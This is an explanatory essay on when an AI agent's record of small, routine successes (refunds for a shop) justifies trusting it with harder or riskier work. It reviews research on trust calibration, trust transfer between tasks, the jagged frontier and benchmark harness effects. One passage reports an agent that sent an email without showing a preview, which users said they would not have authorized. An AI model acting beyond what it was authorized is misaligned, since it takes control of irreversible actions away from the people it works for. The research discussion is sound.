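# Generalizing trust from an AI agent's easy successes to harder, higher-stakes tasks

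## The argument from past successes to a new task

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task by taking actions itself, such as issuing a payment, sending an email or changing a file, rather than only giving advice. People often start an agent on routine work and build up a record of the tasks it has done and how each one turned out. They then have to decide whether that record justifies handing over work that is harder, longer or unfamiliar, or work where mistakes would do more harm. To decide, they must infer from cases they have observed to one they haven't. Employers make the same kind of inference whenever they promote someone. It is often sound, but its soundness depends on how the new task relates to the old ones.

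### The refund agent

In an invented example, the owner of a small online shop lets an agent handle refunds. The agent reads the customer's request, looks up the order, applies the shop's returns policy, and either pays the money back or declines. It has handled 200 refunds under $50, and the owner has seen no error. Of these, 190 were standard. In the other 10, the customer and the shop disagreed about whether a refund was due, but the documents settled the matter.

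The owner is considering four extensions:

- a standard refund of $5,000, with the same steps and the same policy;
- a small dispute in which the evidence is contradictory, say a courier's photograph of a parcel at the door and a building log with no delivery that day;
- reconciling a year of the shop's accounts;
- negotiating a contract with a supplier.

"It has done well so far, so let it do this" leaves out most of the reasoning. Written out, the argument needs five premises.

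1. The recorded successes were real.
2. The target task, the one the owner is thinking of handing over, is of the same kind for the agent as the tasks in the record.
3. If the target task is harder or longer, the agent's reliability falls little, or falls by an amount the owner can predict.
4. The agent behaves the same when more is at stake.
5. The resulting chance of success is high enough for the cost of failure.

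Grant premise 1 from here on: all 200 refunds were correct, and no mistake slipped past the owner.

The owner uses premises 2 to 4 to get from a success rate in the record to a chance of success on the target task, and premise 5 to compare that chance with a loss. Suppose the agent gets one standard refund in 1,000 wrong, whatever the sum, and each error loses the whole sum. The average loss is 5 cents on a $50 refund and $5 on a $5,000 refund. If the agent saves the owner $2 worth of time per refund, delegation pays for the $50 refund but loses money on the $5,000 one, even though the agent's error rate is the same.

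| Target task | What changes from the record | Premises most in doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Standard refund of $5,000 | The sum at risk | 4 and 5 |
| Dispute with contradictory evidence | The difficulty of the judgment | 3, and perhaps 2 |
| A year of accounts | The length of the work | 3, and perhaps 2 |
| Supplier contract | Nearly everything | 2, and after it all the rest |

Safety engineers have long had rules for this kind of argument. The international standard IEC 61508, which covers electronic systems that protect people from dangerous machinery and processes, allows a device to qualify as "proven in use" based on its history. A technical guide from the 61508 Association (2023) calls the requirements very demanding. The user must have recorded hours in use, a formal system for collecting failure data that separates safe failures from dangerous ones, evidence about the manufacturer's management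 and quality, and evidence that the new application is clearly comparable. According to a support page from Omron, a maker of industrial controls, the earlier conditions of use must be the same as the new ones or sufficiently close, and any difference means the claim also needs analysis and testing. This comparability condition is premise 2, but here the user has to prove it. The shop owner has 200 outcomes, but no log of near misses and no settled account of what "sufficiently close" would mean for an agent.

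### Difficulty, novelty and stakes

People usually call a task "big" when it is hard, unfamiliar and important, as the supplier contract is. But a task can have one of these properties without the others, and they put different premises in doubt. Difficulty is how likely the agent is to fail the task. How hard a person finds the task can be a poor guide to this. Novelty is how far the task differs from those in the record. Stakes are what the owner loses if the task goes wrong and whether anyone can undo the loss.

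The $5,000 standard refund raises the stakes but not the difficulty or novelty. The $40 dispute with contradictory evidence is difficult, but the stakes are low and the agent has seen disputes before. If the owner asked the agent to write a birthday greeting to a long-standing customer, the task would differ mainly in novelty. Nothing in the record resembles it, but an agent that can write to customers about refunds will very probably manage it, and a clumsy greeting would do little harm. The accounts are harder to classify because their difficulty comes from quantity. Matching one payment to one invoice may be as easy as a standard refund, but the year's reconciliation contains thousands of matches, and a few bad ones can spoil it.

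Researchers who study delegation make similar but not identical distinctions. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, lists eleven characteristics of a task, including complexity, criticality (how bad failure would be), uncertainty, duration and reversibility. It treats reversibility separately because it changes how much control a task needs. Sending an email is irreversible, for example, unlike drafting the same email. *Ask not what AI can do, but what AI should do* (Lubars and Tan, 2019) divides risk into the probability of errors, the size of their impact, and whether someone must answer for them. However, it uses "difficulty" to mean the effort and expertise a task demands of a person, not the agent's chance of failing.

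*Assistant or Actor* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026) suggests that people react more to whether a task can be reversed than to how important it is. In the experiment, 20 computer science students handed five everyday tasks to OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can run commands, edit files and send messages, and rated their trust from 1 to 5 after each one. Trust was lowest, at 3.10 on average, when the agent wrote and sent an email to a professor, a task the researchers had classed as moderate in stakes. The wish for the agent to ask before acting reached 4.65 on the same task. Checking which file to submit as a graded assignment had the highest stakes of the five but produced no comparable reaction. The researchers attributed the difference to irreversibility combined with visibility to outsiders. That reading is tentative, because the study used only 20 students and mock documents, and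 because the researchers had classed the submission check as irreversible too. In that task, however, the agent only identified a file, which the student could inspect before submitting anything. The stakes therefore seem to depend on the action the agent itself takes rather than on the project it belongs to, so that paying out $5,000 is a different task from recommending the payment.

An earlier survey by Lubars and Tan seems to conflict with this. In about 1,000 responses covering 100 tasks, none of their measures of risk had a statistically significant correlation with how much control people wanted to give an AI system, while trust had the strongest correlation. But respondents only imagined delegating the tasks, and those who rated the same task (about five in each of the survey's two versions) agreed very little. Neither study measures the loss a failure would cause. For premise 5,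 the owner needs to estimate that loss rather than rely on a feeling of reluctance or the lack of one.

### Trust, reliability and delegation

Reliability is the agent's actual chance of success on a stated kind of task under stated conditions, so "99% reliable" has no definite meaning unless both are given. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, a review of the field (2026), warns that rankings of agents and decisions to deploy them vary with the sample of tasks and the mix of difficulties in the evaluation. An agent that appears better than another may be better at some tasks and worse at others. An average success rate also leaves out a lot. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) draws on aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical engineering to divide reliability into consistency from one run to the next, robustness when inputs or tools change, predictability of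 failure, and safety, meaning how bad the failures are. Robustness requires stable performance across the full range of conditions in which a system has to work, and two hundred small refunds cover only a small part of that range.

Trust is a person's expectation that the agent will do a given task successfully. It can become too high or too low without any change in the agent. The standard treatment is Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004), a review of research on how people come to rely on machines. They define trust as an attitude and reliance as a behavior. Trust guides reliance but does not fully determine it. An operator may trust a system but have no time to engage it, or may find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves.

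The relevant behavior here is delegation, which means letting the agent do the task and acting on the result. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) contrasts delegation with consultation, in which a person takes suggestions from an AI system but makes the final decision. This distinction may not apply to an agent that acts on outside systems, because using such an agent is already delegation, as *Delegating or Doing* (2026) points out. Tomašev and colleagues add that delegation transfers authority and responsibility along with the work.

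An owner can therefore trust an agent without delegating to it. The shop owner might expect the agent to get the $5,000 refund right 999 times in 1,000 and still do it by hand, because the arithmetic above favors that. Tomašev and colleagues make the general point that an agent with a high overall reputation, based on the public history of its performance, may still fall short of the threshold that a delegator sets for one high-stakes task. An owner may also delegate without much trust, for instance in the week before Christmas when nobody else is free. And a delegation can go wrong even when the work comes out right. Pochampally and colleagues found that students regretted delegating when the agent acted without showing them a preview, even where they rated the result a success. They objected that the agent had done something they would not have authorized, which a record of outcomes alone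 would not show.

The distinction also affects how to read experiments. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) observes that researchers typically test whether trust is appropriate by varying a system's trustworthiness and measuring how much people rely on it. They measure behavior and infer the attitude from it. The paper also takes from earlier work a stricter idea of warranted trust, which requires that the system's trustworthiness cause the trust. If the shop owner expects 99.9% because of an advertisement, the expectation is unwarranted even if the figure is right.

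### What it takes for trust to fit the agent

Lee and See describe the fit between trust and a machine's capabilities in terms of calibration, resolution and specificity. Calibration is how closely a person's trust in the machine matches its capabilities. Overtrust, which is trust above that level, leads people to rely on the machine where they should not, while distrust, which is trust below it, leads them to reject a machine that would have helped them. Lee and See cite paper mill operators who refused automated controllers as an example of distrust.

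Resolution is how finely a person's trust distinguishes levels of capability. Suppose the owner tries out agents that settle 70%, 90% and 99% of disputes correctly, and expects 89%, 90% and 91% from them. The owner is right about the middle agent but barely notices the differences among the three. Resolution matters for the four extensions because a small difference in reliability can mean a large difference in losses. An agent that fails one time in ten causes ten times the losses of one that fails one time in a hundred. A clean record gives the owner little practice at telling these two agents apart, because the owner has never seen which tasks come closer to failure.

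Specificity is the degree to which trust is tied to a particular part of the machine's work (functional specificity) or to its state at a particular time (temporal specificity). Suppose the refund agent's true success rate is 99.9% on standard refunds and 90% on disputed ones. Its clean record is consistent with this, because an agent with a 90% success rate on disputes handles ten in a row correctly about one time in three. If disputes are 5% of the work, its overall success rate is about 99.4%. An owner who expects 99.4% on every kind of refund is well calibrated about the agent as a whole but overtrusts it by more than nine percentage points on every dispute. If disputes grow to half the work, the overall rate drops to about 95% although the agent has not changed.

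People easily lose temporal specificity when a machine has worked for a long time. Lee and See cite the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose automated navigation system malfunctioned. The crew still trusted the system as they had when it worked, so they did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. The shop could face the same problem if the courier's tracking data were wrong one day, or if an update replaced the model behind the agent.

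High specificity prevents careless extrapolation among functions the owner has watched, but it helps less with a function the owner has never seen. An owner who trusts the agent strictly function by function has no view on whether to trust it with the supplier contract. *Trust Considerations for Explainable Robots* (2020) describes the same problem with robots. People need "local" trust in each function, because a robot may not be equally trustworthy in every context, but they also need a picture of its overall abilities to judge how far to trust it in new scenarios. To judge whether the agent can be trusted with the contract, the owner likewise needs something more general than the refund record taken item by item.

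### Why generality makes the inference harder

Lee and See name three kinds of information that such a general judgment could use: performance (what the machine has done), process (how it works, and whether its methods suit the situation) and purpose (what its designers built it for). For a single-purpose machine, people can base much of the judgment on process and purpose. A person who knows that a thermostat switches the heating on below a set temperature can work out what it will do on a colder night than any so far. They can also use its purpose to judge where its record stops applying, so they wouldn't take ten winters of reliable heating as evidence that it can run a lift.

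For a general-purpose agent both supports are weak. The owner cannot read off from the model's workings how it will weigh a courier's photograph against a building log. The designers' intent excludes very little, because they meant the agent for refunds, accounts, contracts and a great deal else. That leaves performance, and performance is tied to the tasks that produced it. Biswas and colleagues say that people can learn a system's reliability step by step when it does one task, and that this assumption breaks down for a multipurpose system whose accuracy differs from task to task. (Their experiment also found that people carry their expectations from one task into the next.)

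*Multi-Task Trust Transfer for Human-Robot Interaction* (Soh, Xie and colleagues, 2019) models trust in a robot that does many things as a function, which assigns a level of trust to each task and changes as the person watches the robot work. Earlier models used one number that rises and falls with the machine's performance, which is adequate when the tasks are fixed or vary little. Reliability should also be treated as a function of the task. The refund record gives the owner 200 observations of that function, 190 of them at practically the same point, and the four extensions are at other points. How much the owner can infer about those points depends on how smooth the function is, that is, on whether tasks that look alike to the owner have similar success rates. The boundary between what current AI systems can and cannot do is uneven enough that researchers call it a jagged frontier.

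The refund agent's record of reading accurately and following policy is still some evidence about how it would handle the supplier's draft contract, because the same underlying model would read both, whereas the thermostat's record is no evidence about the lift. The model's generality gives the owner a reason to extrapolate, but it doesn't show how far the extrapolation holds, and that is harder to find out when the record covers only small refunds. Tomašev and colleagues warn that an agent could inflate its reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk work. Here the owner made the selection, choosing small refunds because they were a safe place to start.

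## How people carry trust from one task to another

After watching the refund agent work 200 times, the shop owner has some expectation, perhaps a vague one, of how it would handle disputes, accounts and contracts. Research on such expectations began before AI agents existed, with studies of people who supervised industrial machinery and had to decide when to leave it on automatic.

In *Trust between humans and machines, and the design of decision aids* (1987), the psychologist Bonnie Muir applied an account of trust from research on close relationships to machines. She divided trust into predictability, dependability and faith. A machine is predictable if it behaves the same way each time. Dependability is a judgment about the machine itself. An operator who has seen it cope when something could have gone wrong concludes that they can rely on it. Faith is the belief that it will also cope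 in situations the operator has not seen. The refund record mostly shows that the agent is predictable, but handing it the supplier contract takes faith.

In the research on couples, faith came last, after partners had learned to predict and depend on each other. Muir and Neville Moray tested this order for machines in *Trust in automation. Part II* (1996), in which operators ran a simulated milk pasteurization plant and could leave a pump on automatic control or take it over. They found the reverse order, with faith the best predictor of an operator's overall trust early on, then dependability, and then predictability. If the same holds for AI agents, the owner had a view of the agent before the first refund and has only adjusted it in light of the agent's record. Biswas and colleagues found something similar with an AI assistant. Before people had seen it attempt the task, their belief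 in its accuracy was about 8 percentage points higher for each extra point on a five-point scale of general willingness to trust automation.

Muir and Moray also found that when one function of an automatic component went wrong, operators trusted its other function less, but they did not lose trust in an independent component of the same plant. Keller and Rice (2010), in *System-wide versus component-specific trust using multiple aids*, found a wider spread. People in a simulated flight task steered while monitoring several gauges, which had automated aids of differing quality, and they treated a perfect aid much like an unreliable one beside it. Both results may be explained if people extend trust, or distrust, across whatever they regard as one machine. A general-purpose agent looks very much like one machine, since the owner gives it refunds, accounts and contracts through the same chat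 window.

### Two demonstrations and three predictions

Soh and colleagues tested whether seeing a machine perform one task changes people's trust in it on another. They ran the same experiment in two settings, with 32 people recruited on a university campus. In the household setting, a one-armed mobile robot in a mock studio apartment picked up objects such as an apple or a glass cup, or drove itself around the room. In the driving setting, participants wore a virtual-reality headset and rode in a simulated self-driving car that parked, merged and handled junctions.

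Each setting had 12 tasks. Participants first sorted them by category and difficulty, so the difficulty levels reflect each participant's own judgment. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how strongly they agreed that the robot could do each of three tasks. Next they watched two demonstrations, either both successes or both failures, and rated the three tasks again. One of the three matched the demonstrated tasks in both category and difficulty, one only in category, and one only in difficulty.

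Trust carried over much more between similar tasks. After the household demonstrations, trust in a task of the same category differed from trust in the demonstrated task by 0.28 points on average, compared with 1.78 points for a task of the other category. In both settings, ratings also changed more for tasks in the demonstrated category. One participant who had seen the robot pick up a soda bottle trusted it with a can of chips because the shapes were similar.

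Ratings for the other category also changed, which Soh and colleagues take as evidence that trust transfers between categories, though less than within them. This evidence is weaker because they measure change as an absolute difference, so a participant who wavered between 4 and 5 counts as having changed, and no comparison group rated the tasks twice without seeing a demonstration.

Among people who had seen successes, trust in a harder task differed much more from trust in the demonstrated task than trust in an easier task did. The average gaps were 1.25 points for the easier task and 2.43 for the harder one in the driving setting, and 0.5 and 2.0 in the household setting. The preprint gives the two household figures in the opposite order, but this must be a slip, because the surrounding sentence, the chart caption and the driving results all put the smaller gap on the easier task.

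Soh and colleagues conclude that success transfers more readily to easier tasks than to harder ones. However, they measured the gap between trust in the two tasks after the demonstration, rather than how much trust rose, so people's prior expectations could explain the whole pattern. Even if no trust transferred, the gap would be small for someone who saw the robot follow a moving person, because they already trusted it to drive to the table. It would be large for someone who saw the robot drive to the table, because they would still doubt that it could follow a person. Either way, an owner who regards contradictory disputes as hard will probably stay doubtful about them after watching 190 standard refunds go well.

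After failures the pattern seemed to reverse, with failure on an easy task counting against harder ones more than the other way round, although this result did not meet the researchers' 1% significance threshold. One participant reasoned that a robot unable to get around a stationary item could not follow a moving one. (What people conclude when an AI system gets an easy question wrong is a larger subject, with experiments of its own.)

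The participants also completed a questionnaire by Muir on their general trust in the robot. Their scores correlated at 0.93 to 0.94 with trust in tasks like the ones they had just watched, but only at 0.5 to 0.6 with trust in tasks of the other category. On those figures, if an owner says they trust the refund agent in general, we can infer a lot about how much they trust it with refunds but much less about how much they trust it with contracts.

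These findings all come from 32 young adults who each saw two demonstrations and had nothing at stake. The owner's 200 refunds are a far longer record, and Soh and colleagues did not test whether trust keeps spreading to other tasks as successes accumulate.

### A map of tasks

Soh and colleagues turned these findings into the model of trust as a function over tasks. In its Bayesian version, a person starts with a score for every task. A standard S-shaped curve converts each score into a level of trust between 0 and 1. When the robot succeeds at a task, the scores for that task and for tasks near it go up.

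How much the neighbors move depends on a formula called a kernel, which measures similarity:

k(x, x′) = exp(−d²)

Here x and x′ are two tasks, and d is the distance between them on a map that the model learns from people's ratings. Similarity is 1 for identical tasks, 0.37 at a distance of 1, and 0.02 at a distance of 2. After a single observation, a neighboring task's score changes by the change in the observed task's score multiplied by the similarity between the two tasks.

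Similarity is the same in both directions, so the kernel alone cannot explain why people trust a robot with easy tasks after it succeeds at hard ones, but not with hard tasks after it succeeds at easy ones. The model therefore needs a prior for difficulty, which gives lower starting scores to tasks that people expect the robot to fail. In the more successful of two variants, the researchers set this prior by giving the model imaginary earlier successes and failures.

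An example with invented numbers shows how the result depends on the prior. Suppose the owner's score for standard refunds is 1, which corresponds to 84% trust, and the score for contradictory disputes is −0.5, which corresponds to 31%. The similarity between the two is 0.6. If the owner sees successful refunds that add 1 to the refund score, the dispute score rises by 0.6, bringing trust to 98% for refunds and 54% for disputes. If the owner instead sees successful disputes that add 1 to the dispute score, the refund score rises by 0.6, bringing trust to 69% for disputes and 95% for refunds. The transfer is 0.6 in both cases, but successful refunds leave trust in disputes near 50% because it started low.

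Models of this kind predicted people's ratings better than a model with a single overall level of trust. Soh and colleagues trained them on all tasks but one and predicted trust in the missing task. Their best model, which used a small neural network to correct Bayesian updating, was off by about 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1 in both settings, while the single-level model was off by 0.20 for the household tasks and 0.22 for driving. When the models predicted new participants' ratings in the driving setting, similarity alone did no better than the single-level model (both were off by 0.208), but adding the difficulty prior cut the error to 0.176.

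The models learned their maps from the words in the task descriptions, which led to a predicted trust of 0.83 that the robot could "navigate to the moon", a mistake no participant would have made. But people also have little besides a description to go on when they have never seen the agent do a task. The shop owner may think of a contradictory dispute as close to a standard refund partly because the shop files both under refunds.

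### Beliefs that outlast the task

Biswas and colleagues tested transfer between tasks with much less in common. Their 240 participants used one AI assistant to check sentences for grammatical errors, plan a day's travel and answer questions about pictures, in varying order. In each task's ten rounds, participants chose whether to answer or let the assistant do it, then saw the correct answer and estimated the chance that the assistant would get the next one right. The researchers scripted the assistant's answers, fixing its accuracy at 30% on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures.

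People carried part of their beliefs about the assistant from one task to the next. A belief 10 points higher at the end of one task went with a starting belief 3 to 4 points higher on the next, depending on the statistical model. Someone who finished one task 40 points more optimistic than another participant would therefore start the next about 12 to 16 points more optimistic. Beliefs also influenced choices. Based on the average relationship between belief and choice in the experiment, the more optimistic person's odds of letting the assistant answer would be roughly a quarter to a third higher.

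Some of this apparent carry-over may reflect general optimism about AI. An optimistic person will give high estimates both at the end of one task and at the start of the next, even if the first task has no influence on the second. In an appendix, Biswas and colleagues remove such stable differences by comparing each participant only with themselves, and the effect nearly vanishes (0.4 points for every 10, not distinguishable from zero). This result is inconclusive because the method tends to understate carry-over when there are only two observations per person, as here. Another of their checks uses the assistant's actual accuracy on the previous task, which did not depend on participants' personalities because the tasks were randomly ordered. Ten extra points of accuracy raised the next starting belief by about 0.9 points. The assistant was 60 points more accurate on the picture task than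 on grammar, so coming from the picture task instead would raise that belief by about 5 points. Carry-over looks real, but the figure of 3 to 4 points probably includes some general optimism.

Within each task, people learned in the right direction but slowly compared with Bayes' rule, which prescribes how far a belief should move given how firmly it is held. That firmness can be expressed as a number of imaginary past cases. Someone who believes the assistant is 70% accurate, with the firmness of ten imaginary cases, should go up to 72.7% after one correct answer and down to 63.6% after one wrong one. The researchers estimated each person's firmness by asking in advance how one right or wrong answer would change their belief. Participants moved about half as far as the rule prescribed based on these predictions. Noise in the predictions would also make people look slower than they were,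 and fewer than half of the rounds passed the strictest check on prediction quality. With looser checks, participants still moved just under half as far as prescribed.

Slow learning makes a mistaken starting belief last longer. Suppose someone comes to the grammar task expecting 80% accuracy, again as firmly as if they had already seen ten cases, and then sees the assistant get three out of ten right. By Bayes' rule, their estimate should fall to 55%. If they learn at half that speed, it falls only to about 67%, more than double the assistant's actual accuracy.

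### Whether a rational user would start afresh

Resetting trust completely for a new task is right only if success on the earlier task carries no information about success on the new one. Biswas and colleagues treat any carry-over as irrational because a multipurpose system may perform differently on different tasks, but this doesn't follow. Pupils also perform differently in mathematics and physics, yet a teacher who knows a pupil's mathematics mark can better guess the physics mark.

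The amount of carry-over that would be rational has a simple form. Let m₁ be the current belief about the first task, μ₁ and μ₂ the average accuracy of AI systems on the two tasks, s₁ and s₂ the spread of accuracy among systems, and r the correlation between the two accuracies. If the relationship is a straight line, the best starting belief for the second task is

μ₂ + r × (s₂ / s₁) × (m₁ − μ₁)

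Under Bayes' rule, if the spreads are equal, each extra 10 points of belief about the first task should add 10 × r points to belief about the second, where r is the correlation between the two. Carrying over 3 to 4 points is therefore right if the correlation is 0.3 to 0.4, too much if it is lower and too little if it is higher. Carrying over nothing is right only if the correlation is zero.

The experiment can't show which of these cases applies to real systems, because it used only one simulated assistant, whose accuracy on each task was fixed. Carry-over did mislead people within the experiment. Each of the three accuracy levels appeared once, so the assistant's accuracy on the next task averaged 75% after the 30% task and 45% after the 90% task. Nobody had told the participants about this pattern, and people would hardly expect it outside a laboratory. A better test would use several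 assistants, some good at everything and others good at only one thing, and check whether people carry over more with the first kind. Biswas and colleagues fixed the accuracies to compare participants' beliefs with a clean benchmark, which was a reasonable choice for measuring how fast people learn within a task.

The shop owner needs to know how strongly an agent's success on refunds correlates with its success on disputes, but this is hard to determine.

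### How uniform people expect an AI system to be

People seem to assume that this correlation is high. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (Kelly, Kumar and colleagues, 2023), 203 online workers answered sets of 12 trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, they estimated their own score and that of a teammate, either another person or an AI system. Two thirds of the workers then saw the true scores.

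Workers who received no feedback expected an AI teammate to beat them by 3 questions out of 12, and a human teammate to beat them by 0.8. Feedback reduced this optimism, but after 16 sets, workers still rated the stronger AI teammates about 0.6 questions above human teammates with similar scores.

Kelly and colleagues studied workers' beliefs about separate topics using item response theory, a method from educational testing that explains a score by the difference between the test-taker's ability and the difficulty of the questions. They applied it to the scores workers estimated for a teammate, which gave them the ability each worker attributed to that teammate. For both AI and human teammates, a model with a separate ability for each topic fitted the estimates better than a model with a single ability, so people did notice strengths and weaknesses. However, they expected an AI system's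 abilities to rise and fall together much more than a person's. When the weaker AI teammates did worse than expected in the first round, workers lowered their estimates on all four topics, including mathematics and video games, where the estimates had already been too low.

Kelly and colleagues call this a "general intelligence" bias, because the AI teammates' true scores varied across topics much as the human ones did. But they created that similarity by picking language models separately for each topic to match the AI teammates to the human ones. A worker who thought an AI teammate was one system was therefore judging something closer to a group of systems. The experiment shows what people expect and that they revise those expectations slowly, but it can't show that a real AI system's performance varies as much across topics as a person's. It was also limited to trivia questions and the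 language models available in January 2023.

The workers also relied on their own performance more when judging other people than when judging AI systems. When they thought they had done badly on a set, they lowered their estimate for a human teammate, but their estimate for an AI teammate changed much less. So an owner who finds a dispute baffling might expect a new employee to struggle with it but not expect the same of the agent.

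### Trust in the agent and permission to act

By contrast, Pochampally and colleagues report that the 20 students in their study set their trust separately for each task. Students trusted the agent least, and most wanted it to ask before acting, when the task was sending an email to a professor. On the other four tasks, trust averaged between 3.80 and 3.95 out of 5, and the wish for the agent to ask first averaged between 2.40 and 2.85.

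The two sets of findings conflict less than they seem to, partly because they answer different questions. Biswas and colleagues asked how likely the assistant was to be right. A student who wants to see an email before it goes out may still think it will be good. One student had told the agent to send the email and still thought it should have stopped for a review, in case there was context to add or leave out. Pochampally and colleagues suggest that beliefs about competence may carry over from task to task while preferences about control stay specific to the task. Their closing survey is consistent with this, as 14 of the 20 students rated the agent more capable than an ordinary chatbot and 18 rated it riskier.

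The studies also made different comparisons. If one student's trust falls from 5 to 4 when the agent turns to email, and another's falls from 3 to 2, the average drops by a point, which looks as if people set their trust separately for each task. But the student who trusted the agent more before still trusts it more now. Biswas and colleagues looked for this second pattern, which averages for each task cannot rule out.

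The students rated the email as the agent's least successful work, at 3.70, against 4.30 or more for every other task. Some may have trusted the agent less with the email because they thought it had done that task less well. If so, irreversibility explains less of the drop in trust than the researchers suppose. Quality is a weaker explanation for the students' demand for approval, since all 20 named the missing confirmation step as a risk of the email task.

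A larger survey also suggests that people distinguish between having an agent do a task and giving it final authority. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 289 US adults about AI agents in 45 imagined situations from nine areas of life. People were more willing to automate communication and travel than health care or professional work. In their written answers, many wanted the agent to carry out much of a task while they kept oversight or final authority. Their willingness to automate communication is therefore compatible with the students' reaction to the email, because an agent that drafts an email and waits for approval would satisfy both groups. Greater trust was associated with a greater wish to automate, although nobody in the survey had seen an agent perform.

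In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) watched 20 professionals work on a data-science assignment with a coding agent. Participants' stated willingness to delegate was only weakly related to how involved they stayed. Records of how often users let agents act without approval would therefore be better evidence of delegation than users' own ratings.

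The assignment also shows where requiring approval gives little protection. Participants had to build a model to predict which employees would leave a company, but the data did not record who had left. Without direction, the agent invented a stand-in for the missing outcome and then predicted it from the same columns it had used to create it, which produced a high but meaningless accuracy figure. Eleven of the 20 notebooks that participants submitted contained this error. Ma and colleagues found that participants who delegated more finished more of the assignment but were also more likely to submit an invalid solution. They also found that participants who trusted the agent more felt more confident but did not produce better work.

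The shop's accounts for the year are more like this assignment than like the email. The agent would not send anything to an outsider or pay anyone, so the owner would feel little of the unease that made the students want a confirmation step. If the owner's confidence from the refunds has spread to the accounts, that unease will not temper it, and a reconciliation with a few bad matches may look as finished as a correct one.

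## Similar-looking tasks and the jagged frontier

Premise 2 is that the target task is the same kind of task for the agent as those in the record. The shop owner can judge this only by how the tasks look to a person, such as whether they involve the same documents or would take an employee about the same skill. The best-known evidence that such judgments can be wrong is an experiment in which management consultants used GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023.

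### One firm and two assignments

Dell'Acqua, McFowland, Mollick and colleagues (2026) studied 758 early-career consultants at Boston Consulting Group for *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*. The paper circulated from September 2023 and appeared in *Organization Science* in March 2026. Each consultant first did a practice assignment without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned them to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 plus videos and documents on using it well. Their results could affect their bonuses.

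About half of them developed an idea for a new shoe through 18 small tasks, such as proposing ten ideas for a neglected market, dividing the market into segments, and drafting a press release. The other half advised the head of a fictional company on which of its brands had the most room to grow.

| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 with training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoe: average quality (1 to 10) | 4.4 | 5.7 | 5.9 |
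| Shoe: share of the 18 tasks completed | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Shoe: minutes to finish the first 17 tasks | 84 | 61 | 65 |
| Brand: correct recommendation | 84% | 71% | 60% |
| Brand: minutes spent | 38 | 31 | 26 |
| Brand: coherence of the argument (1 to 10) | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

On the shoe tasks, consultants with GPT-4 worked faster, completed more and produced better work than those without it. On the brand case they were also faster, but they were right less often, by an average of 19 percentage points across the two GPT-4 groups. The GPT-4 group that received training was right least often, although the difference between the two GPT-4 groups was only weakly significant.

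For the brand case, the consultants had a spreadsheet of company figures and notes from interviews with insiders. The spreadsheet looked complete, but details in the notes changed what the figures meant. When the researchers gave GPT-4 the instructions and both sources, it reached the wrong conclusion. The published sentence explaining this is garbled, so the exact reason is uncertain, but the task's design suggests that GPT-4 relied on the figures and gave too little weight to the notes.

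Graders who did not know the right answer also scored how coherent and persuasive each recommendation was. They gave higher marks to consultants who had used GPT-4, even when the comparison included only consultants who had chosen the wrong brand. A manager who judged these recommendations by how well they read would have had no warning that some were wrong.

This experiment gave the jagged frontier its name. Senior people at the firm had designed the two assignments to be about equally complex, and both came from the same line of work, but using GPT-4 helped with one and made results worse on the other.

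### How far the experiment reaches

The researchers designed the brand case to be a task at which consultants would excel and GPT-4 would struggle, and they tested and revised it several times until it met that goal. The result shows that such tasks exist in ordinary professional work, but not how common they are. The share of consulting tasks outside GPT-4's frontier might have been one in three or one in fifty.

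The experiment also included only one such task. Its designers judged it to be as hard as the shoe tasks, but the results can't confirm this, because graders scored the shoe tasks out of ten and marked the brand case right or wrong. No consultant did both assignments, so the experiment couldn't show whether success with the shoe tasks would have led people to trust GPT-4 with the brand case.

The experiment also measured people consulting an AI system rather than delegating tasks to it. Between 60% and 71% of GPT-4's users still found the right brand, so many of them must have corrected the model or guided it to a better answer, help that an agent acting alone would not have had.

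The model dates from the spring of 2023. Dell'Acqua and colleagues expect tasks to move inside the frontier as new models appear, and a current model might well solve their brand case. The shop owner needs to know whether current systems still have weak spots that a person wouldn't expect.

### A gap that closed within months

ARC-AGI-3, a set of small turn-based games, shows how quickly a weak spot can disappear. The games come without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported at the launch in March 2026 that people with no prior knowledge had solved all 135 games, while every leading model scored below 1%. The scoring exaggerates the difference because it penalizes extra moves. A model that solves a level in ten times as many moves as a good human player gets only 1% for it.

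By late July, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.2%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra later scored 62.7% in one test setup and 99.9% in another.

Astra's two scores differ because of the harness, the software that shows a model the state of the game, carries out its moves and determines what it retains between them. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes both versions. The standard harness let Astra carry forward notes it chose to keep. The other, the Provider Adapter, preserved the model's internal reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations. The better run also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter even with its reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points more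 than it scored at maximum effort in the standard harness.

An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had shown a similar difference. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the company's surprise that a model which had solved long-standing problems in mathematics did so badly at puzzle games. It did badly partly because the official harness discarded its reasoning after every move. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Sol scored 7.8% with that harness and 38.3% after OpenAI changed two settings. That is nearly a fivefold rise, but OpenAI's title gives a threefold one, so the two figures may come from different sets of games. Either way, some of the model's apparent unevenness came from its setup.

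A track record therefore applies to a model together with its tools and settings. If the shop's software supplier changed how much of a conversation the refund agent retains, the agent might handle a long dispute differently, even under the same model name. The 200 refunds would then be weaker evidence of how the agent would perform.

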